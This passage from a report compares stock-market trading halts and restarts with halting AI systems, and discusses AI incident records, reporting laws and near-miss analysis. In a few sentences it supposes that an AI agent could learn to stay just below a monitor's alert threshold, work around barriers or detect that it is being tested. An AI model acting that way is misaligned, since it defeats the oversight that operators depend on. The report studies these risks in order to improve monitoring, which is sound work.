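| 13% | All stock trading stops for another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | The market closes for the day | The market closes for the day |

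The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and advisers from trading firms, recounts the several attempts it took to set these levels. The first rule, approved in 1988, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, then about 12%. As share prices rose, 250 points became a much smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points in 1997, but when the breaker first tripped, on October 27 of that year, 350 points was only 4.54%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, the Dow lost another 200 points, and a second trigger closed the market for the day.

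The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at a 10% fall. That was too high to halt trading during the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, approved the current levels in 2012. These levels first triggered a halt in March 2020.

Halts in single stocks are far more common. Under a rule called limit up-limit down, each stock may trade only within a band around its recent price. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the limits set in 2012 as 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others, measured against the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the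 Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites studies in which prices that reached the edge moved away within five seconds over 90% of the time.

### Restarting through an auction

In ordinary trading, an exchange matches orders as they arrive, so a large sale can push the price down sharply if few buyers are present. After a halt, the exchange that lists the stock reopens trading with an auction. It collects orders without carrying them out and publishes the price at which the most shares would change hands, along with any surplus of buyers or sellers. Traders can respond by adding orders. At the reopening time, the exchange carries out the matching orders at a single price, and ordinary trading resumes.

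### August 24, 2015

Share prices fell steeply around the world on the morning of August 24, 2015. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in individual securities that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* quotes an estimate that more than 1,000 of them were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares themselves. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* puts the number of affected funds and similar products at 327, which works out to at least three halts each on average.

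The repeated halts suggested that something was wrong with the restarts. The ICI, a trade body for investment funds, concluded that the rules had been effective at stopping trading but that reopening was "quite a different story". Its members had reason to blame the exchanges' rules instead of their own funds, but the heads of two exchange companies also blamed the rules.

One fault was that the auctions could not move prices far enough. Suppose a fund last traded at $95 and the buy and sell orders waiting for the auction would balance at $88. Under the old rules of NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many funds, a security priced above $50 could reopen no more than 3% from its last price, which here means no lower than $92.15. Many sellers would still be waiting when ordinary trading resumed, and they could quickly push the fund into another halt. A second fault was that other exchanges could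 resume trading after ten minutes even if the listing exchange had not reopened the stock, which drew orders away from the auction.

The SEC approved changes to both rules in January 2017. *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017) requires other exchanges to wait for the listing exchange to reopen the stock, unless a technical failure prevents it from doing so. A companion order (Federal Register, 2017) changed the auction. If the fund halted at $95, the bottom of its band, the auction may now set a price as low as $90.25, or 5% lower. Because the orders balance at $88, the exchange extends the halt by five minutes and lowers the limit by another $4.75, to $85.50. The fund can then reopen at $88. If the balancing price had fallen below the new limit, the exchange would have kept extending the halt.

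The old rule let trading resume elsewhere once enough time had passed, while the new one also requires buyers and sellers to agree on a price within the limits. The exchanges began using the new auctions in November 2017, and their best test came in March 2020. NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX used such extensions when they reopened funds after the market-wide halts, but Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that, across the four days, funds without the extensions were more likely to halt again within 5 minutes and within 30 minutes. The funds on the three exchanges may have differed in other ways, but they all went through the same halts on the same days. Nasdaq has since added the extensions.

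Trading on August 24 also exposed a fault in the market-wide circuit breaker. The breaker did not trip because the S&P 500 appeared to fall by only 5.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC staff's summary, reports that the largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8%, and that the shares it held were down 8% at up-to-date prices. The index used prices from each stock's listing exchange, and by 9:35 a.m. the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its companies in the index. For the rest, the index, and therefore the breaker, still relied on Friday's closing prices. The company that calculates the index later began using prices from all exchanges.

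### Halts without a cause

The records also showed that some single-stock halts had no good reason. When a stock opened without a trade, the exchanges sometimes centred its band on an inaccurate price, so trading could halt without any unusual movement. The exchanges changed the calculation, and the number of halts dropped significantly.

The timing of the bands also caused problems. They were twice as wide as usual for the first 15 minutes of each day, and more than 21% of all pauses and episodes at the edge of a band came in the five minutes after they narrowed at 9:45 a.m. In February 2020 the exchanges stopped widening the bands at the opening. They estimated that the number of stocks reaching the edge of a band in those 15 minutes might rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day, but they expected traders to adjust their prices to the narrower bands. They could not test this with past records, which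 covered only trading under the old rule. The SEC accepted the change, and the exchanges promised to analyse its effects.

### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in either direction in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

The breaker tripped on its first trading day, January 4. Notices from Hong Kong's stock exchange operator, HKEX, starting with *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), record a halt in Shanghai from 13:12 to 13:27. The market fell further after reopening, then closed early. On January 7, HKEX reported a halt from 9:42 to 9:57. Trading resumed for about a minute before the index's loss reached 7%, and the market closed for the day at 9:58 after only 13 minutes of trading. Officials suspended the breaker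 that night, making it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016).

According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a spokesman for the Chinese regulator said that the circuit breaker had not been the main reason for the slump but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so an investor who saw trading resume after a 5% fall had good reason to sell at once, before a further fall closed the market until the next day.

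The designers could have seen the risk in existing records. The American halts of October 1997 also had low triggers set close together, and the second trigger closed the market. American reviewers thought this design might have added to the selling. Applied to China's own past prices, the breaker would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer alone, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank.

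### Four halts in March 2020

The American market-wide circuit breaker tripped four times in ten days as the coronavirus pandemic spread. Each halt came after a 7% fall and lasted 15 minutes.

| Date | Start of halt | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

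The SEC asked the exchanges to study these halts, and the MWCB Working Group published its review a year later. The mechanism had mostly worked. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began, and the exchanges had to cancel them. The main futures exchange learned of each halt from a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute late, by which time some 4,400 contracts had traded. The group recommended that more firms take part in yearly tests.

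The review also concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it, citing lower price volatility after the reopenings and about as many auction orders as usual.

The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm but found the evidence that they had calmed the market inconclusive. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) gives three reasons. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Prices usually settle down as the morning goes on, with or without a halt. And some stocks became more volatile after trading resumed. The SEC still made the rule permanent, but the exchanges must report on any market-wide halt within six months and review any fall of more than 5%, even if it does not trigger a halt.

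### Comparing halts with what might have happened

Measuring a halt's effect requires an estimate of how trading would have gone without it. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) compared halts in single stocks with "pseudohalts", periods of the same length and time of day when a stock's price moved about as much relative to the market but trading continued. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, while the extra volume continued into the third day.

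Exchange officials called these halts at their own discretion, often because a company was about to release news. The halted stocks may therefore have had more important news than the comparison stocks. The researchers adjusted for how much the media covered each event and still found an effect, but coverage is only a rough measure of how much the news mattered to investors.

Automatic pauses remove the official's judgment. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) used Nasdaq order records to study the single-stock pauses introduced after the flash crash. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change after a pause, so that influences common to both cancel out. Pauses interrupted price trends and helped prices absorb new information, but they also increased volatility and widened the spread between the best prices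 offered by buyers and sellers, which makes trading more expensive.

A market-wide halt is harder to study because no American stock keeps trading normally, so researchers have to use other days or other markets for comparison. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* applies difference-in-differences to the halts of March 2020. It finds higher volatility and wider spreads immediately after reopening, but also more trading, and especially more buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the exchanges that run the breakers, announced a more favourable study in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. That study found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative, although spreads widened, according to Investment Executive. Both studies draw on millions of trades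 but have fewer independent observations than that, because thousands of stocks went through the same four halts.

The studies provide little evidence that a halt makes the next few minutes calmer, but more that it helps buyers return and prices adjust. Whether a halt succeeded therefore depends on which of these effects the regulator wanted.

Comparing two halting rules is easier than comparing a halt with no halt. SEC economists compared limit up-limit down with the simpler single-stock circuit breaker it replaced and, by some methods, found fewer extreme, quickly reversed price swings under the new rule. Another SEC analysis found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller stocks under the new rule, but inaccurate price bands, which the exchanges later corrected, may explain this.

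### Behaviour near a threshold

A breaker can also change what people do before it trips. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) models a market in which some investors are more optimistic than others and borrow to buy more shares. While the market is open, these investors can sell a little at a time as prices fall. A halt would leave them in debt and unable to sell, so they cut their holdings before it comes. Their selling lowers the price, and volatility rises sharply as the price nears the threshold. This makes a halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect. The paper also reports supporting evidence from market data. In the model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or because of mistaken beliefs.

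In 2016 an advisory panel cited China's experience when it recommended raising the first American threshold from 7% to 10%. The MWCB Working Group disagreed after March 2020. It pointed out that on March 11 the index fell by 6.07% but did not go on to reach 7%. On the four days with halts, the index kept falling after the market reopened but never reached 13%.

This is weak evidence against a magnet effect. Between the start of the single-stock rule in 2013 and the 2021 review, the index fell by 6% on only five days, and on four of them it went on to fall by 7%. Either a magnet effect or the pandemic could have produced that pattern. Investors also had less reason to fear the 13% level than China's 7% level, because it would have stopped trading for 15 minutes rather than the rest of the day. No American fall has come close enough to the 20% level to show how investors would behave near a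 full closure.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful practice for AI developers is to record every pause in the same form, along with the events that almost caused one. American exchanges publish quarterly statistics and a yearly review on the LULD Plan's *Reports/Studies* page. The LULD Operating Committee's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* compares the year's pauses with the previous year's and breaks them down by time of day and type of security. The rules are still changing, and the exchanges sent the SEC another amendment in May 2026. An AI developer could publish how often its monitors paused a system, how many alerts nearly led to a pause, how long staff took to respond and what happened in the first days after each restart.

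That last item matters because a halt can work and the restart can still fail, as happened in August 2015. The halting mechanism also needs regular tests, which might have revealed the futures exchange's one-minute delay before March 2020.

Thresholds also need maintenance. If the hospital halts its chatbot after ten reported dosing errors in a month, ten errors will mean something different once the chatbot has ten times as many users, just as 350 points did in 1997. A threshold based on the error rate per 10,000 questions would stay useful for longer. People may also change their behaviour as the limit approaches. After the ninth report, staff who depend on the chatbot might classify the next error as too minor to count. An AI agent trained under a monitor could similarly learn to stay just below the level that sets off an alert. A developer can check for this by looking for an unusual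 number of cases just below the threshold.

The restart procedure for trading halts applies less well to other technologies. A fall in share prices may be a correct response to bad news, so there may be nothing to repair. A 15-minute halt can help because people use the time to read the news, find money and place orders, but taking a faulty chatbot offline for 15 minutes does not fix it. The reopening auction checks only that buyers and sellers can agree on a price, not whether the price is right, and nobody has to show that the cause of the fall has gone.

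Exchanges can accept such a low standard because they can halt a stock again within minutes and cancel some of the mistaken trades. The hospital could switch its chatbot off again just as quickly, but it could not reverse an overdose.

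## What incident records can teach about later risk

Stock exchanges record what happens before trading stops and after it resumes. Records of AI incidents mostly end with the harm or the first reaction to it, so they are of limited use for deciding whether to restart a halted system.

### What the AI databases contain

Perez counted halts in the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit compiles mainly from news reports. His May 2026 copy held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify the rest. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 972 without a halt and 241 with a halt.

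The models also classified the 972 systems that kept running by whether anyone could have stopped them. In 340 cases, someone had the means and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but something it required was missing. Perez counts 506 of these as legal gaps, where the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to use it or to make someone else use it. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Its errors and racial skew were well documented, but no institution was set up to suspend it. The other 126 were technical gaps, where someone would first have had to invent or build a way to stop the system.

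The balance between legal and technical gaps varies with the type of system. Among systems that act over many steps with little supervision, 5 of the 35 gaps were legal and 30 were technical. Among physical harms, 13 were legal and 51 were technical. An operator restarting an AI agent therefore shouldn't assume that it can stop the agent a second time. For example, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September 2026, after the period covered by Perez's data.

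Perez notes several limits besides the underreporting of stops that prevented harm. The two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of cases. Agreement did not guarantee a correct answer either, since Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five. The share of legal gaps is large partly because one rule classified deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is screening such content in advance would classify many of those cases as technical gaps instead.

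The definition of a stop also matters for restarts. A security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and resumed its patrol, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez's rules don't count the mall's withdrawal as a stop, because the harm was already complete, but they do count Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Both cases would require a decision about whether to return, so the 241 stops don't include every case in which someone had to make that decision.

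*When AI Fails, What's Next?* examines what people did after incidents, using a larger collection of 9,705 entries from three databases, with one news article per entry. A language model found a reported response in 6,902 entries, and the researchers classified 6,893 of these. Investigations were the most common response, appearing in about a third of the classified entries. Restrictions on a system or its use appeared in roughly a fifth to a quarter, depending on the database.

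These figures describe what news articles reported, and the press often covers lawsuits and fines but seldom covers internal repairs. A company's promise to fix a product counts as a response even if the company did not keep the promise, and the researchers did not check whether any response reduced harm or prevented a recurrence. Some incidents may also be counted more than once, because the researchers did not remove duplicates across databases.

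Restarts are especially hard to find in this collection. When a company shuts a system down and later restores it, the restoration is categorized as "Incident Response & Recovery", which also covers containing the harm and coordinating the response. Searching that category can't separate systems that returned from those that were only contained. Restarts are also likely to be missing from the articles used for the AI Incident Database, because the researchers used the first report linked to each incident, which will usually have appeared before any restart.

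*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the same databases but reports a much lower figure for withdrawals. It examined 1,060 incidents and found that the party responsible had made some statement in 51% of them, while only 4% led to the end of a product or feature. The earlier figure of a fifth is higher largely because it includes temporary and partial restrictions. Neither figure shows how many halted systems later returned to use.

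Developers could supply the missing details, but few do. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found official responses from developers, deployers or others for only 48 of the 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. They accept the criticism that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for other developers to avoid the same mistake. They cite the Uber crash as an exception. Because it was a transport accident, public investigators examined it and published their findings, and a researcher was later able to identify 24 separate sources of risk in it.

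### The missing information about restarts

To learn from a restart, a later reader needs to know what the operator had to show, what evidence it produced, when and how widely the system returned, and whether the fault came back. None of the four studies recorded these as separate items. The table uses invented entries to show how the hospital group could record them for its chatbot.

| Information | Example entry | What a later reader could learn |
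|---|---|---|
| Restart condition | Fewer than one dangerous dose per 1,000 answers | Whether the hospital set a standard before it saw the results |
| Evidence | 3,000 clean answers to real patients' questions, each checked by a pharmacist | How strongly the evidence supported the decision |
| Date and limits of return | March 3, adults only, one clinic | How long the halt lasted and how cautiously it ended |
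| Use since the return | 40,000 answers by June 30 | How many chances the fault had to reappear |
| Recurrence | Two dangerous doses, both from the old fault | Whether the repair worked |

A count of repeat incidents means little without a count of how often the system was used. Two dangerous doses in 40,000 answers is a rate of one in 20,000, but two in 400 is a rate of one in 200, which would be unacceptable. News databases can't supply the total number of uses, because journalists don't know how often people used a system without trouble.

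Some other fields keep records of what happens after a halt. A registry followed natalizumab patients after the drug returned to the market, and exchanges publish how prices moved after each trading halt. In both cases a regulator made participation a condition of doing business. AI developers have no comparable duty to report how a restarted system performs.

### What the law makes companies report

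New reporting laws will produce better records than newspapers can, though they concentrate on the incident and say little about the return.

The EU AI Act's reporting rule (European Commission, *Article 73*) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm. The provider has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law. It may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

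To protect evidence, the article also requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The provider doesn't have to wait for permission, and it is unclear from the text whether an urgent repair counts as an investigation. The hospital's supplier could avoid the problem by saving a full copy of the faulty chatbot, including its instructions, its drug table and the conversation that went wrong, before changing anything. Engineers could then repair the version in use while investigators studied the copy, which is much easier to make for software than for an aircraft.

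It is unclear how much Article 73 of the AI Act requires today. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the reporting duty as in force since August 2, 2026. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and that the Commission had yet to publish its final guidance on reporting. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns. For that to work, reports must describe similar events in similar terms, which is hard to achieve without final guidance.

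Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate reporting duties. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, their reports should include any failure of the safeguards and any patterns found in monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Near misses are therefore reported mainly as background to a serious incident. A developer that has had hundreds of near misses might have nothing to report if none of them led to a serious incident.

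OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was an early test of the EU AI Act's incident-reporting rules. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. In October, Euronews described lab incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

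California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident presents an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The last item is valuable because the public seldom hears of internal incidents, but none of the four concerns a halt or a restart.

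Outsiders will see little of what the office collects, because the bill exempts incident reports from the state's public records law (California Legislature). Critics also consider the law too narrow, CalMatters (2025) reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A chatbot that gave one child an overdose would therefore probably fall outside the law's scope. The office must send the state legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the first summary due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

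Confidentiality is useful because companies are likely to be franker in private and a public report could help attackers. But the office could publish the missing restart information without exposing a weakness. It could report, for example, that a developer resumed training after 11 days, that outsiders had checked the repair, and that the fault had not recurred in six months.

### How successful halts hide risk

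More complete reporting would not solve a problem with every record of halts, which is that a halt that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. Effective halts therefore make a system look safer in the record and make the ability to halt it seem less necessary.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a chatbot for a year. Monitors halt 100 of the chatbots before they do any harm, and 9 of the other 900 seriously harm a patient. The recorded rate of harm is 9 in 1,000, or 0.9%.

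That figure is the risk from chatbots with monitors, but someone might take it as the risk from the chatbots themselves. The risk without halts depends on what the 100 halted chatbots would have done, which nobody saw. It is still 0.9% if none of them would have hurt anyone, and 109 in 1,000, or 10.9%, if all of them would have. The record alone can't narrow this range. If 30 of the 100 would have done harm, the rate is 39 in 1,000, or 3.9%, more than four times the recorded figure.

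The monitors halted the 100 chatbots because they looked dangerous. Of the chatbots that kept running, 1% did harm. If the same rate applied to the halted chatbots, one of them would have done harm, and the overall rate would be 1%. That assumption is reasonable only if the monitors were no better than chance at identifying dangerous chatbots.

The error is largest for the decision to restart. If 30 of the 100 halted chatbots would have done harm, then restarting one of them without a repair carries a 30% risk of harm. An official who relied on the overall record would put the risk at 0.9%. Under the break-even rule with a limit of 5%, that official would restart a chatbot that should stay off.

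The same uncertainty can hide needless halts. The earlier values were a loss of 19 for a bad outcome and a gain of 1 for a year of sound service. If 30 of the 100 halted chatbots would have done harm, the halts prevent a loss of 570 and lose 70 in sound service. If only three would have done harm, the halts prevent a loss of 57 and lose 97 in sound service. The halts break even if five would have done harm. Supporters and critics of the monitors could both cite the same record, because it doesn't show how many of the halted chatbots would have done harm.

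### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers know this problem from models that predict which patients will become seriously ill. Doctors treat the patients the model marks as high-risk, and many of them recover. If researchers then retrain the model on the new records, it may learn that such patients usually do well and give similar patients low scores. Doctors who trust those scores may leave them untreated.

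Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that the more a prognostic model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will seem to get worse. Simply refitting it to recent data may not help. They recommend including the treatments in the model, so that it can distinguish a patient who was never in danger from one a doctor rescued. For AI systems, this means recording every halt and restriction alongside the outcome.

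Van Geloven and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, show that part of the confusion comes from asking an unclear question. They set out four ways to define a patient's risk when treatment may begin later, and illustrate them with patients who have severe kidney disease and may receive a transplant. Their definitions carry over to the 1,000 chatbots:

| Question about the chatbots | Answer |
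|---|---|
| How many do harm, with halts used as they are now? | 0.9% |
| How many either do harm or are halted? | 10.9% |
| How many do harm before anyone halts them? | 0.9% |
| How many would do harm if nobody halted them? | 3.9%, if 30 of the halted ones would have |

A hospital planning how many injured patients to expect needs the first answer. An official deciding whether to remove the monitors, or to restart a halted chatbot without repairing it, needs an estimate of the fourth. Only the fourth requires an assumption about events that never happened, so anyone who reports it should state that assumption.

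### Estimating what a halt prevented

Operators can narrow the range of 0.9% to 10.9% by collecting the right information when a halt begins. The hospital should save the version of the chatbot, its instructions, the conversation so far, the monitor's reading and whatever the chatbot was about to do. It should also note who or what ordered the halt and why. The hospital can easily record these details at the time but often can't reconstruct them later, particularly if the developer has since updated the model.

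Researchers can use these logs to compare cases just above and just below the threshold. Suppose each monitor gives its chatbot a danger score from 0 to 100 and halts it at 80. A chatbot that scores 79 is probably much like one that scores 81, but only the first keeps running. If 100 of the chatbots scored between 75 and 79 and five of them did harm, then about 5% of those that scored between 80 and 84, or slightly more, would probably have done harm had they kept running. If 40 of the 100 halted chatbots fell in that range, about two of them would have done harm.

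Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Its main weakness is that it works only near the threshold, so it reveals little about the other 60 halted chatbots, which had higher scores and may account for most of the prevented harm. The small numbers also make the estimates imprecise, since five cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The comparison becomes unreliable if staff adjust scores to keep a chatbot just under 80, because the chatbots on either side of the threshold are then no longer alike.

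Replaying the halted cases in a simulation can cover the higher scores. The operator restores the saved state in a sealed copy, leaves out the halt and observes what the system does next. Driverless-car companies do this when a safety driver takes the wheel. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall and colleagues at Waymo reported 18 actual collisions and minor contacts during about six million miles of driving in Arizona. Their simulations of what would have happened if the safety drivers had not intervened added another 29, more than half of the total.

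Simulating a car for a few seconds is easier than simulating a patient, who may ask a second question, ignore the answer or call a doctor. An AI system can also behave differently each time the same case is run, as OpenAI found when it replayed its long-running model's failures. An operator can partly allow for this by running each case many times. If a halted chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 30 of 100 replays, its chance of doing so was probably between about 20% and 40%, provided the simulation is realistic and the chatbot doesn't detect that it is a test.

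When the possible harm is minor, the operator could also run an experiment. For example, when a question about clinic opening hours trips the monitor, the hospital could let the chatbot continue in a random half of cases and compare the results. This would give the most direct answer, but it would be indefensible for questions about a child's medicine.

### Scoring near misses in nuclear power

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has studied lesser events at nuclear plants that could have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt. The programme estimates how close plants came to core damage in these events, because core damage itself is so rare that counting cases reveals little about whether plants are getting safer.

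Analysts start with a plant's report of a fault, such as a failed pump. They use a model of that plant that lists the ways an accident could develop and how likely each safety system is to fail. They mark the pump as failed in the model and calculate the probability that enough of the remaining systems would also have failed to damage the core. If the plant ran for months with a hidden fault, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that time. An event counts as a precursor if the calculated probability or increase is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

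In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Because nobody was hurt and no coolant escaped through the hole, a list of accidents would have left the event out. The programme scored it at about six in a thousand, well above the level for a significant precursor. The plant did not restart for two years.

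A hospital could score its near misses more simply. Suppose its chatbot recommends an adult dose for a toddler, as in the case that led to the halt. If half of parents would follow the advice without checking, and one in ten of their children would be seriously harmed, the score is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 5%. On average, twenty such answers would cause one serious injury. There is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that they would cause none, so a hospital with twenty near misses and no injured children may have been only moderately lucky.

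Such scores also supply the number missing from the example of the 1,000 chatbots. If analysts scored each of the 100 halted chatbots and the scores averaged 0.3, they would expect 30 of them to have done harm, which gives the overall rate of 3.9%. The halts would then add to what analysts know about the risk instead of concealing it.

A score is only as good as the model behind it. Nuclear engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and a plant's design changes slowly. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI agent will find a way around a barrier, and an AI system may fail through a sequence that no analyst has listed. Even so, rough scores could help an operator decide which near misses to investigate first. They would also show where the estimate was weakest. The hospital, for example, could survey parents to check the assumption that half of them would follow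 the advice.

Existing AI incident databases do not support this work well. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms as well as actual ones, but Perez found that it does not label near harms consistently, so nobody can tell what share of its entries are near harms.

### How people interpret near misses

Even good records of near misses can make people less careful. In a near miss, something goes wrong but no harm results, and people often give more weight to the lack of harm than to what went wrong.

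In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made several questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version, but the outcome differed. The mission either succeeded, failed because of a design flaw, or ran into a problem caused by the flaw but was saved by the spacecraft's lucky position. Participants rated the manager whose mission was saved by luck about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and above the one whose mission failed.

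Another experiment put participants in charge of a rover on Mars. They learned that a severe storm was almost certain, and that driving through it carried a 40% risk of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had driven through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

Some of this difference could be sensible. If the 40% figure was only a guess, a few safe drives are a reason to lower it. But they are a weak reason, because a rover facing a 40% risk in each storm has a 22% chance of surviving three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216). Such a large change in behaviour would need much stronger evidence. The FAA made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX when it relied on one crew's safe landing.

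Later studies found the same pattern with more familiar dangers. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked people whether they would buy flood insurance. Those who learned that a property had escaped damage in earlier storms were less likely to buy it, and this was also true of people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. A second experiment asked people whether they would evacuate before a hurricane. Near misses still had a strong effect when the researchers changed the stated probability of damage.

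A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they see it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. This held for hurricanes threatening a home, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deepwater oil drilling, among people with different amounts of experience of the danger.

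Most of these experiments used invented scenarios, and an overlapping group of researchers ran them, so independent tests would be valuable. Evidence from real companies is consistent with their results, though it comes from members of the same group. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses that showed clear signs of danger, but not after those that didn't.

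People can easily mistake a successful halt for a sign of safety in the same way. If the hospital switches off its chatbot and no child is hurt, staff may remember the night as a false alarm and press for a quick restart. The wording of the incident record could influence them. Staff who read "The pharmacist caught the error" may conclude that the system worked. The danger is clearer if the record says "The child would have received an adult dose if the parent had not called a pharmacist." But a vivid account can lead people to overestimate a small risk, so the record should include the estimated 5% chance of serious harm and the assumptions behind it.
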